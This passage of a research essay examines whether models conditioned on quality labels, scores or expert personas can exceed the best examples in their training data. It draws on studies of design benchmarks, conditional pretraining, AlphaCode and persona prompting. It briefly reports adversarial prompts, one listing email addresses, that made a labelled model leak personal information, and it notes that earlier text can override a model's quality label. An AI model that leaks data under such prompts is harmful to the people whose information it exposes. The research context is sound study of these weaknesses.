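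In a simulation by Yuan and colleagues with 16 hidden numbers and designs of 64 numbers, the average score first rose almost in proportion to the target and then fell. As scores fell, the designs moved further from the surface and became less like the training data. Yuan and colleagues also tested an image generator, Stable Diffusion, with an artificial score that happened to favour colourful pictures. As the target rose, the predicted score kept rising, but the gap between predicted and true scores widened. The pictures became more colourful and then visibly worse.

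The theorem allows a lot of label extrapolation. Under its assumptions, noise-free scores have a standard deviation of at most 1, so with 16 hidden numbers, a target of 16 is at least 16 standard deviations above the average. No realistic data set contains such a design. The model can still handle that target correctly, because with a straight-line score and a bell curve, doubling the target doubles the average of the corresponding hidden numbers. A trend learned from ordinary designs therefore holds far beyond them. But few real scores keep rising in a straight line. For example, longer legs may make a robot faster only up to some length, beyond which it falls over.

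A later guarantee, from *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024), doesn't require a separate score predictor, but it still weakens as the requested designs differ more from the training data. *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise concludes that the right target depends heavily on the data's coverage.

### When a model gives the scores

The superconductor results are also weakened because the proposals' scores are themselves predictions. The random forest ranks held-out materials from the same collection well, with a correlation of about 0.92 between predicted and measured ranks, but this does not show how accurately it scores a strange formula from a generative model. It assigns a temperature to any list of 86 element amounts, including one that no chemist could make. Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that such stand-ins may be inaccurate and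 accept this to keep the benchmark practical.

*Overconfident Oracles* (2025) compared 12 methods for designing DNA and proteins, using several learned scorers that differed in architecture or only in training seed. The methods' rankings varied between scorers, probably because the scorers generalise poorly to sequences far from their training data. This is particularly serious for label extrapolation, since a higher label is meant to produce such sequences. The two DNA-binding tasks avoid the problem by using measured values, and on them the typical proposals of MIN and DDOM did not clearly beat the data.

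Larger design spaces still require a learned scorer. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* (2025) uses laboratory data to steer generative models for two proteins, an enzyme and a fluorescent protein. In the enzyme, 15 positions can vary, which allows about 3 × 10^19 sequences, too many to measure. The study scores its proposals with a model trained on a large amount of real data. It also finds that generative models trained only on related natural proteins already favour sequences with higher average fitness. Evolution has removed many bad variants from the training data, so some of the improvement over random changes requires neither quality labels nor later selection.

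*A Survey of Deep Learning Methods in Protein Bioinformatics* (2025) reports that proteins that pass computational checks often perform poorly in laboratory tests because they don't fold stably. It also reports that generated sequences closer to the training data were more likely to succeed. If a team generates thousands of sequences, filters them by computer and tests the best few, a success may be due more to the filtering than to the requested score.

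*Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about DNA that controls gene activity. It tested models conditioned on the highest score in each data set, and argues that the fitness of the training data limits what such models can generate. The paper promotes a competing method, but its explanation agrees with Bayes' rule. *Generative machine learning for protein design* (Wanasekara, Wagle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 generative methods and still lists design beyond well-represented protein families and the use of experimental feedback as current limitations.

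## Language models pretrained with quality labels

The designs in the previous section had measured or simulated scores, but nobody has graded the billions of sentences that a language model learns from, so researchers usually have a program label their quality. Models trained with these labels write cleaner text and pass more tests than models trained without them. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether a model can surpass the best text in its training data, because ordinary training text usually already qualifies for the highest label.

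### A good token and a bad token

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe a method called conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They split their training text into segments, which are sentences of prose or lines of code, and a scoring program rates each one. Segments that reach a threshold rating get a token meaning "good" in front of them, and the others get a token meaning "bad". Korbak and colleagues left 1% of segments unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability. The model then trains by ordinary next-token prediction. To generate text, the user starts with the good token and blocks the model from producing the bad one.

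"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" tests training with quality labels on three tasks. For toxicity, a classifier estimates the probability that a sentence is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. For personal information, a program counts items such as names, addresses and phone numbers per character. For Python style, a program counts violations of Python's style guide per character. Each model had 124 million parameters and was trained on 3.3 billion tokens. It then generated 4,096 short samples, which were scored with the same classifier or program used for its training data.

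Average toxicity fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labels. For personal information, using labels from the start worked better than adding them later. The model trained with labels throughout averaged 0.0013 items per character, compared with 0.0018 for models that saw labels only in the last half of training and 0.0023 for those that saw them only in the last tenth. On Python style, training with labels beat every method except filtering, which discards the worst documents.

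### No level above "good"

Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes conditional training as an approximation of the target given by Bayes' rule, here with a two-valued label. If we label the hundred essays from the first section this way with a threshold of 7, all fifty of author A's essays count as good, and a perfectly fitted model asked for good essays averages 7.4. With a threshold of 9, it averages 9. With a threshold of 12, no essay gets the good token, so the model never learns what the token means.

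Raising the threshold is the closest equivalent in this method to requesting a higher label, and it stops being useful once the threshold exceeds the score of the best segment in the data. Korbak and colleagues varied the threshold and examined the trade-off between clean output and general ability. They chose a threshold of zero violations for both personal information and Python style, which is the strictest possible, and a probability of about 0.056% for toxicity.

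No text can have fewer than zero violations, and plenty of ordinary text has none. These tasks therefore leave no room to beat the best example. The models didn't consistently match it either. If every output had lived up to its label, the personal-information score would have been zero, and the average toxicity of 0.0011 is about twice the threshold for a good sentence. (A few very toxic samples could account for much of that average.)

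Korbak sees an advantage in staying close to human text, because the model is then less likely to exploit flaws in the scoring function. He also lists evaluating systems more capable than their evaluators as an open problem. Labeling work better than the best human writing would raise this problem, because the scorer would have to distinguish such work from writing that is merely very good.

### What a model gains from bad text

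The comparison with filtering is more informative. Korbak and colleagues discarded documents with poor average scores and repeated the remaining ones until the model had trained on the same number of tokens. The filtered model's output was the cleanest or second cleanest on every task. However, on personal information and Python style, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method did. The measure of general ability was

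average over GPT-3's texts of log(GPT-3's probability of the text / the model's probability of it)

The measure compares the small model with GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI, or, for the Python task, with a related model trained on code. A low value means that the small model also finds the larger model's texts likely. Conditional training had the best trade-off between this measure and clean output on toxicity, and no method beat it on both counts on the other two tasks. It was also slightly better than ordinary training at guessing the last word of a passage. A rude comment can still teach a model grammar and facts, and the label lets the model learn these without becoming as rude. Similarly, in the Atari results, cloning only the top fraction of scarce data did badly.

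Conditional training's advantage over filtering may come partly from finer labels. Filtering removes a whole document even if most of its sentences are fine, while conditional training labels individual segments. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling segments worked much better than labelling whole documents.

Bad text seems to have helped programming ability less. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, conditional training did no better than filtering, and only filtering caught up with ordinary training, when each model had 100 attempts per problem. The test set-up may have contributed, because nearly every line of code in training followed a good or bad token, while the test had only one good token, at the start.

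Another method, reward-weighted regression, gives each training segment a weight of e^(reward/β). It improved the scores only slightly, probably because bad segments still get substantial weight. In the toxicity task, the reward is minus the probability of toxicity and β is 1, so the most toxic sentence possible gets a weight of e^(−1), or 37% of the weight of a perfectly clean one. The model still learns to imitate a lot of toxic text. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of tokens in bad segments. It greatly reduced toxicity, but the model became poor at guessing the last word of a passage, and the method did little for the other two tasks.

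### AlphaCode's correctness tag

A correctness label for computer programs also has no level above "correct". *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes DeepMind's system for solving programming-contest problems. Its training data contain 13,328 problems with an average of about 920 human solutions each, of which 36% are correct. During training, a line above each problem labels the solution that follows as correct or incorrect, and during generation this label is always "correct".

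Further lines give the problem's difficulty rating and the techniques it may require. The rating describes the problem rather than the programmer, so a high rating is not a request for better code. Contestants can't see the rating or the techniques, so the program picks both at random for each attempt, choosing ratings between 800 and 3500. This improved results, possibly because it made the attempts more varied.

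AlphaCode generates up to millions of programs per problem and runs them on the few example tests in the problem statement. About 99% fail, even though every prompt asked for a correct solution. The model has learned what correct solutions look like but usually can't produce one for a new problem. If 1% of its programs pass the examples, ten chosen at random have about a 10% chance of including one that passes, while a million include about 10,000. The system then groups the passing programs by their outputs on further inputs and submits one from each of the largest groups, up to ten in total. Correct programs tend to give the same outputs, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways, so this step works like the vote among chess players.

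According to the paper, the correctness tag improves the solve rate, but the large number of samples is "a critical driving force". Even with the tag, about 99 of every 100 programs fail the example tests, which supports this. In ten contests, the whole system ranked on average in about the top 54%, slightly below the middle of the field. Most of the training solutions came from the same contest site, so the 2022 system was almost certainly well below the best programmers in its training data.

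### Addresses and internal features as labels

A label can indicate quality indirectly. CTRL, a language model from 2019, used control codes taken from the source of each text, such as its web address or its section of Reddit. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) put the address of each document's website in front of the text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without addresses.

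Gao and colleagues' main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens of text labelled with web addresses. It averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The test prompts contained no address, so the gain came from learning more from the same text, not from requesting a better source. Gao and colleagues also tried topics and addresses scrambled into meaningless codes as labels, and concluded that addresses help mainly by showing which documents belong together. A label can therefore make learning more efficient without containing readable information about quality.

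The address can also select a kind of output. In one experiment, the model answered questions without seeing any solved examples first:

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan, an anonymous image board | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

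Gao and colleagues also invented a web address for each of the ten tests, such as a site for a "fact quiz master". With solved examples in the prompt, these addresses raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model gained 0.1 points. A model can evidently respond sensibly to a label it has never seen if the label consists of familiar words. This was not label extrapolation, however, because an invented quiz site is not a better source than a real one.

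When a quality label is in the same token sequence as the text, the text can override it. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that would provoke bad output. These prompts provoked less bad output from the labelled models on average, but one that listed several email addresses made the labelled model produce 0.058 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.036 for the worst prompt found for the ordinary model.

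Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the problem with a model that learned from several sources f, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, its prediction is

p(next token | text so far) = Σf p(next token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)

A few sentences in the style of Reddit raise the probability the model assigns to Reddit as the source, so whoever writes the earlier text controls which source the model imitates. With a label that states the source, the model doesn't have to infer it from the text. To keep the text from interfering with the label, Castillo and colleagues process labels in a separate network, which the text-generating network can read but not change. They also splice together pieces of different documents in training, which makes the earlier text less reliable evidence of the source and the labels more useful.

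Castillo and colleagues take their labels from the internal activity of another language model, which a sparse autoencoder breaks down into thousands of features. Many of these correspond to a recognisable property of the text. After removing unclear features and merging similar ones, they had 844 labels, which a user can request or rule out for the next stretch of text. They report that their 3-billion-parameter model follows such requests more reliably under attack than comparable models do. A user can easily request a combination of labels that no training text has, which might lead to a kind of stitching. But the labels describe text without ranking it, so a user can't request a higher rating than the training examples received.

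### Five grades of quality

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a finer quality scale on much larger models. A language model graded each document's style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency from 1 to 5. It also gave an overall grade, which became a label from "low" to "high" at the start of the document. In another version, a short written critique replaced the label.

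A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with these labels averaged 48.7% on eight tests, compared with 43.1% for ordinary training. Most of the gain was in mathematics and programming, and only documents on those subjects had labels in this experiment. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 35.8% to 50.2%. Cui and colleagues report that, in some settings, ordinary training needs up to 2.8 times as much computation to reach the same score, even after counting the computation used for grading.

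This efficiency has a different cause than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. When Cui and colleagues continued training an existing model with labels but tested it without a label, it did about as well as a model with ordinary training. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from using a label at test time to request a particular kind of text.

Cui and colleagues also state that labels let a model reach levels that ordinary training on the same data cannot. On some tests, the ordinary model stopped improving before it caught up with the model trained on labels, even after many passes through the data. But the ordinary model imitates all of the data, good and bad, so the best documents may be well above the level it reached. The tests also can't measure quality above that of the best documents. An answer to a school mathematics problem is either right or wrong, and the data surely contain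 many correct solutions to similar problems. A higher score shows that the model gets such problems right more often, but it doesn't show that the model's best solutions are better than those it learned from.

The results for a stronger model show how much depends on the comparison. It had 12 billion parameters and had already seen 18 trillion tokens when Cui and colleagues trained it further on mathematics or code:

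| Test | Before further training | After ordinary training | After training with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 92.1% | 78.3% | 87.5% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 77.6% | 66.1% | 69.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.0% | 59.7% | 70.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 59.6% | 60.0% | 55.3% |

Further training on mathematics lowered the model's scores on both mathematics tests, and the labels only made the drop smaller. The model improved on only one of the four tests, by 11 points.

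The gains were also smaller when the data were already good. When Cui and colleagues used labels to fine-tune a model on three carefully selected sets of questions and answers, its average score rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points. We would expect this if the labels work by separating good text from bad, because selected data contain less bad text.

The top grade is also not very demanding. One document that received 5 out of 5 in every category, with the comment "a masterclass in technical education" from the grading model, is a short explanation of how to test statistically whether dogs are heavier than cats. Requesting "high" therefore means requesting clear textbook prose, which is far from the best mathematics ever written. For code, a higher grade did not always lead to better results. Cui and colleagues suspect that their general-purpose grading rewards conventional code more than good code.

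With written critiques, users can describe the quality they want in their own words. In the experiment on continued training with a general mixture of text, critiques raised the average to 55.7%, compared with 53.1% for the five labels. Some of this advantage came from the prompt, because critiques also raised the average from 46.8% to 49.6% for a model that had never trained with labels. Cui and colleagues modelled their prompt critiques on ones in the training data, including glowing ones, so the prompts did not describe higher quality than the grading model had already attributed to some of the training text.

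### Asking for more than the top grade

No published experiment seems to have prompted a language model with a quality score above the highest in its pretraining data, or graded its output against the best training documents. Cui and colleagues already have most of what such a test would require. For one of their fine-tuning sets, they had the grading model compare documents in pairs, calculated a continuous score for each document from the results, and then divided the scores into the usual five levels, labelling the best 15% "high". Training with the continuous scores instead would let a user enter a number above the maximum.

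Withholding the best documents, as *Design-Bench* does with designs, would make the results easier to judge. Researchers could train a model only on documents graded 1 to 4, ask it for a 5 and a 4 under the same conditions, and grade both outputs against the withheld documents. If the label is an ordinary number or word, the model may already know from other text that 5 is more than 4, and the test would show whether it can apply this knowledge to the quality of its own writing.

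## Prompting for an author better than any in the data

Most language models learn from text without quality labels, but the text contains many clues to its quality, such as an author's name, the journal an article appeared in, or a note that code passed all its tests. Users can put such clues in a prompt. They can also try label extrapolation with a description instead of a number, by describing an author better than any in the training data and hoping the model will write what that author would have written.

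### Where the idea comes from

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, compared such prompts to the target return of a Decision Transformer. A language model continues code better when the prompt presents it as an expert's work rather than an amateur's, much as a Decision Transformer plays better when given a high target return rather than a low one. Branwen argued that users can therefore ask a model for performance directly, even for more than a given amount of reward, and that larger models will be better at working out what such performance looks like.

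Sutskever made a similar argument about people. When Patel asked where a model would get the insight of a person who doesn't exist, Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of ordinary people. He argued that to predict text well, a network has to learn how thoughts, feelings and ideas lead people to write what they do. It should then be able to guess what someone with a new set of characteristics would write. He said this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". Later in the interview, he said he expected future models to suggest fruitful research ideas, but he didn't think this would let people solve problems they couldn't solve before.

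*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives a reason to expect models to gain abilities beyond those of the people who wrote their training data. Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "1022117, 1009, 1013". The person who made the list only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model sees the product first, so to predict the rest it has to find the factors, which could mean trying up to 169 primes. Yudkowsky acknowledges that very large primes would make this far too hard for any current model. Similarly, researchers write the results section of a scientific paper from their measurements, but a model has to predict those results.

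A perfect predictor would therefore produce answers that the authors could not have worked out from the same starting point, even without a quality label. But training only rewards good predictions and doesn't guarantee them. A commenter on the post pointed out that knowing the lowest possible training loss is little help in predicting the loss a particular network will reach.

Better prediction doesn't necessarily mean better writing. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess which mistakes they will make, and who makes the same mistakes when she plays them. She may be much more capable than her character, but the audience only sees the character. His argument therefore allows for superhuman ability inside a network without showing how to bring it out. The superior-author prompt is an attempt to do so by giving the model a more capable author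 to imitate.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) explains why prompting for an author better than any in the data may fail. It treats a language model as a predictor of the text that might appear in its training data. Suppose the model could solve a problem that no living person could plausibly solve. Given the title of a paper that claims to solve it, the model should still predict a paper that fails, because such a paper would most likely fail.

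Hubinger and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), it generated text saying that there was unfortunately no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, it generated text announcing a full solution and promising a set of principles and strategies. The second text looks like a more serious attempt, but it only claims to contain a solution, and as Hubinger and colleagues note, we can't tell whether it is the best the model can do.

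One way around the limit is to ask for text from the future, when people may know more. However, GPT-3.5 seemed to write as if it were the present even when the prompt gave a later date. Hubinger and colleagues hope for models that can do slightly superhuman tasks, a more modest goal than an author of unlimited ability.

### What the argument assumes

For a superior-author prompt to work, five things must be true:

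- The model represents quality separately from the author's identity and the topic.
- This representation still means something above the level of the best author in the data.
- The knowledge the author would need is in the model's weights, or the model can derive it from what is there.
- The model can do the author's thinking in the text it generates.
- The model treats the prompt as evidence that such an author is writing.

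The last assumption can fail because the most likely source of an impossibly good text may be a novelist, someone joking or another AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training models on text labeled with its date and web address, so that a prompt can specify a credible source.

### Separating quality from everything else

In ordinary text, quality is correlated with many other traits. Suppose the best proofs in the data are short and mostly about number theory. A model could learn that "better" means more correct, shorter or closer to number theory, and all three would fit the data. If we then ask for a proof by someone better than the best author, the model may produce a very short proof rather than a more correct one.

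The usual reply is that such shortcuts stop working when the data are varied enough. Across millions of authors, some excellent proofs are long, and some terrible ones are about number theory, so a large network should learn a more general notion of quality. We can test this by comparing prompts that tell a model it is an expert with prompts that give it an irrelevant description. Only the expert prompts should improve its answers.

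In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran this test on nine open-weight models from three families. At temperature zero, the models answered 21,575 questions from 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each prompt gave the model either no persona or a short one, such as an expert in algebra, a person with a college education, someone named Gustavo or someone whose favourite colour is green.

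Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks when its persona was an expert in the question's specific field. A mid-sized Gemma model with an even more specialised persona got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on only half as many. Across all models, each step up in the persona's specialisation raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, each step in education by 0.7, and each step towards the right subject by 0.2.

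The models therefore do associate descriptions of expertise with better answers, but the effect is small, and part of it may come from hints in the personas. To create the most specific personas, another language model read each question and named a suitable expert, such as an expert in the properties of the ceiling function (which rounds numbers up). Such a persona indicates which piece of mathematics to use, which could help even if the word "expert" had no effect. Fixed personas, such as "expert in math" for every mathematics question, had no significant effect on average.

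Irrelevant details often mattered more. A name or a favourite colour significantly lowered accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. These figures use the worst of twelve names or six colours, which exaggerates the problem somewhat. If names made no difference and each of twelve independent comparisons had a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, at least one would do so 26% of the time. That could not explain a rate of 59% or a loss of almost 30 points. Explicitly telling the largest models to ignore irrelevant attributes reduced the effect without removing the benefit of expertise, so these models can partly separate the two. The same instructions made things worse in smaller models.

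Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six models with twelve expert personas, each in a minimal, a short and a long version. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the minimal version and 66.3% with the long one.

On MT-Bench, where a language model scores open-ended answers out of ten, the long personas raised scores in five of eight categories. The largest gains were 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science and engineering. Scores fell by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in the humanities and 0.10 in mathematics. In one example, a model with a writing persona produced a more detailed and better organised email to a supervisor, and its score rose from 7 to 9. In another, a model that had correctly calculated the chance of rolling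 at least 3 with two dice got it wrong when given a mathematics persona, and its score fell from 9 to 1.5.

Hu and colleagues suggest that personas strengthen what a model learned from training to follow instructions, such as tone and format, but interfere with recalling facts from pretraining. This explanation fits most of the results, but not the reasoning scores, which rose by 0.40 even though Hu and colleagues list reasoning among the abilities that personas damage.

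The two studies differ on whether expert personas harm accuracy overall, but neither found a large general improvement. Perhaps chat models already answer as well as they can, so asking for an expert changes little. If so, the results don't imply that models lack a general notion of quality. Both studies also used ordinary experts and questions with known answers, so they tested whether a prompt can raise quality within the range of the data. A prompt for a superior author must do this before it can raise quality beyond that range.

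### Above the best author

Even a model that represents quality clearly may fail to extrapolate it beyond the range of its training data, because the data don't determine the response there, as with the request for an essay worth a 12. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a problem even within the range. Accuracy mostly rose with the persona's level of education, but the trend broke at the graduate level, which was the highest and so the point from which a user would want to extend it.

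One reply follows from Sutskever's argument, which treats quality as many characteristics rather than a single number. The model may know each characteristic from different people. Suppose good research depends on ten independent talents, and one author in ten excels at each. The chance that a given author excels at all ten is one in ten billion, so there is about a 1% chance that a group of 100 million authors includes one who does. Yet the data would contain about ten million authors who excel at each talent. An author with all ten would be new only as a combination, so predicting one would be a form of stitching.

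The potential gain depends on how correlated the talents are. If people who excel at one tend to excel at the others, the best existing authors already have most of the ten, and there is little left to combine. There is more to gain if talents are independent, but the model has to make them work together. This can be hard. In the experiments with simulated experts, models often failed to combine two facts they knew unless they wrote out the intermediate step. A careful writer with bold ideas may also need to know when to stop being careful, and perhaps no author in the data has had to learn that.

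Combining talents also can't produce more of any one talent than the data contain. If a problem needs deeper insight than anyone has ever had, the model must extrapolate a trend. With superconductors, the scores levelled off instead. In theory, a simple enough trend can hold far beyond the data, but nobody has shown that the relationship between a text and its author's insight is that simple.

A direct test would use three prompts that differ only in the author they describe: a competent mathematician, the best mathematician who ever lived, and one far better than that. With each prompt, the model would get the same problems, number of attempts and space for reasoning. If the third prompt produced no more correct proofs than the second, the stronger description would not have helped. Comparing both with the first would show whether the model responds to such descriptions at all.

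### Knowledge the author would need

A prompt gives a model no new facts except those it contains. Hu and colleagues make this point about their science persona, which raised scores by making answers better structured. If writing as the better author would require an unpublished measurement, the model can only guess it, just as it can only guess a fact that none of the simulated experts knew.

However, authors rarely use everything that follows from what they know. The factors of 1,022,117 can be worked out from the number alone, and a proof from its axioms. Combining two published findings may also answer a new question, as combining two experts' facts did in the simulation. The assumption is therefore most plausible in fields where the answer already follows from the literature.

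In that case the difficulty is finding the answer. A 600-digit number determines its prime factors just as completely as 1,022,117 does, but that doesn't help anyone find them. Whether the model can derive what it needs depends on how much thinking it can do.

### Thinking in the generated text

A language model chooses each token in a single pass through its layers, but *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that many texts took people hours or days to write. Prompting for a superior author's finished text makes this mismatch worse, because that text might have taken years to write.

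The model can do more steps of computation before answering if it writes out its reasoning first. A network with 100 layers has 100 sequential steps to choose a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, later steps can build on earlier ones, and the longest chain grows to up to 100,000 steps. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that models were bad at multi-step reasoning when they did it silently but quite good when they could think out loud. Hubinger and colleagues agree that written reasoning should let models solve tasks too hard for a single pass through the network.

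Written reasoning doesn't remove the need for a good author, though. Hubinger and colleagues think the model is still predicting what some person would write, and that its reasoning is only as trustworthy as that person. Published papers also leave out most of the thinking behind them, including the failed attempts. The data may therefore contain the best authors' conclusions but only ordinary people's working notes, and it contains no notes from an author better than all of them.

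The best response may be that the individual steps don't have to be better than those in the data. A competent mathematician with unlimited patience could prove things that no real mathematician has had time for. The result then depends on how often the model makes mistakes and how often it notices them. If each step is correct 99.9% of the time, only 37% of 1,000-step chains are free of errors. If the model also catches and corrects nine in ten of its errors, this rises to 90%. Longer and more careful reasoning could therefore surpass the authors in the data even if the prompt doesn't ask for a better author.

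One result from Hu and colleagues fits this explanation. Two of their models had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained to reason at length. In these models, every persona raised scores in reasoning, coding and science, and experts matched to the task did no better than other personas chosen at random. Hu and colleagues think that any long, structured prompt triggers more of the reasoning these models had learned. A researcher who compares a long description of a genius with no description could easily mistake this effect for the genius's ability, so the comparison prompt should be equally long.

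### Imitating admired authors

A prompt for an author who doesn't exist is hard to evaluate, but the output of a prompt for a real author can at least be compared with that author's work. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) came close to doing this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and collected imitations of up to 450 words. These came from 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and from 28 writers in leading creative-writing programmes, almost all of them Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes.

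In one condition, the models got the same instructions as the writers, along with examples of the author's style. In the other, the researchers took 30 of the authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of ChatGPT on each one's complete works. Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose which was better written or closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

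The table gives the results as odds ratios, where a number above 1 means that readers preferred the AI:

| Readers | Judging | AI with prompt only | AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Experts | Quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |

These ratios make the preference for the AI look stronger than it was, because they divide the AI's odds of winning by the human's odds, which counts the same preference twice. After fine-tuning, the experts' predicted chance of choosing the AI was 74% for style and 58% for quality. For general readers, the chances were 80% and 70%. At 74%, the AI's odds are 0.74/0.26 and the human's are 0.26/0.74, so the ratio is about 8.1.

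*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports on the same contest with 131 general readers. It finds that experts preferred the human's text in 82.7% of cases when the AI had only a prompt, but preferred the AI's text in 62% of cases after fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can outdo trained imitators over a page of text. It does not show that a model can surpass its best source, because the model was compared with people imitating the admired author rather than with the author. If the model had copied Atwood's style perfectly, it should have beaten most of her imitators without writing anything better than Atwood. At least some of the tasks described a passage from a real book, such as a novel by Ottessa Moshfegh. Adding the original passage to the comparison would have tested for transcendence, provided that the passage was not in the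 training data.

The results with prompts alone are more relevant to the superior-author proposal, and they are discouraging. Although the prompt named a great author and included examples, experts clearly preferred the human imitations. Fine-tuning the model on the author's books reversed this preference. The researchers attribute the change largely to the loss of features typical of AI writing, such as clichés. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Clichés statistically explained only about 16% of the link between a text looking like AI writing and experts preferring the human version.

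More text by an author did not lead to better imitations within the range the study covered. Perhaps the model had already learned much of what it needed, and fine-tuning mainly removed habits that prompting couldn't. Even the shortest collected works may also have been long enough to teach it the style. Newer models may follow such prompts better, but in this experiment naming a real author did not produce the model's best writing, and an imaginary author gives the model less information to use.

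### Why research is harder than chess

A chess game has a definite result and an engine can grade every move, but research has no equivalent measure of quality. Citations partly reflect luck, as in the earlier example of fashionable topics, and expert readers may disagree. In writing, when readers judged the quality of human texts against those from prompted models, agreement was only 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among experts, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

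General readers liked the prompted models' writing better than the human writing, while experts strongly preferred the human writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers paid most attention to flow, clarity and organisation, while experts looked more closely at the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the use of imagery. Models trained on the two groups' labels would learn different ideas of a better author, and extending those ideas beyond the best text in the data could lead in different directions. The same could happen with research if quick reviewers and specialists value different things.

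Results in research also come late. When Patel asked how to award a billion-dollar prize for alignment research, Sutskever suggested waiting perhaps five years and then rewarding whatever had turned out to be the main result. If quality labels took that long, a model trained today would have none for the last five years of work. The training loop of upside-down reinforcement learning can run many rounds of a video game in a day, but if each round had to wait five years for its labels, ten rounds would take fifty years.

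In many fields, a new result also needs an experiment. Suppose all published evidence fits two explanations of a disease equally well. Even the best possible author could only guess which is right, and would be wrong half the time. A good scientist would design an experiment to find out. If we instead ask a model for the finished paper, it has to make up plausible numbers for the results section. Asking for a better author wouldn't make those numbers real, and could make it harder to spot that they were invented.

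Mathematics is closer to chess, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it if it is written in a formal language. Recent models' results in mathematical research don't isolate the effect of a prompt, because developers have also trained these models with reinforcement learning. In a later interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested that some of this training uses tasks inspired by the tests the models will face.
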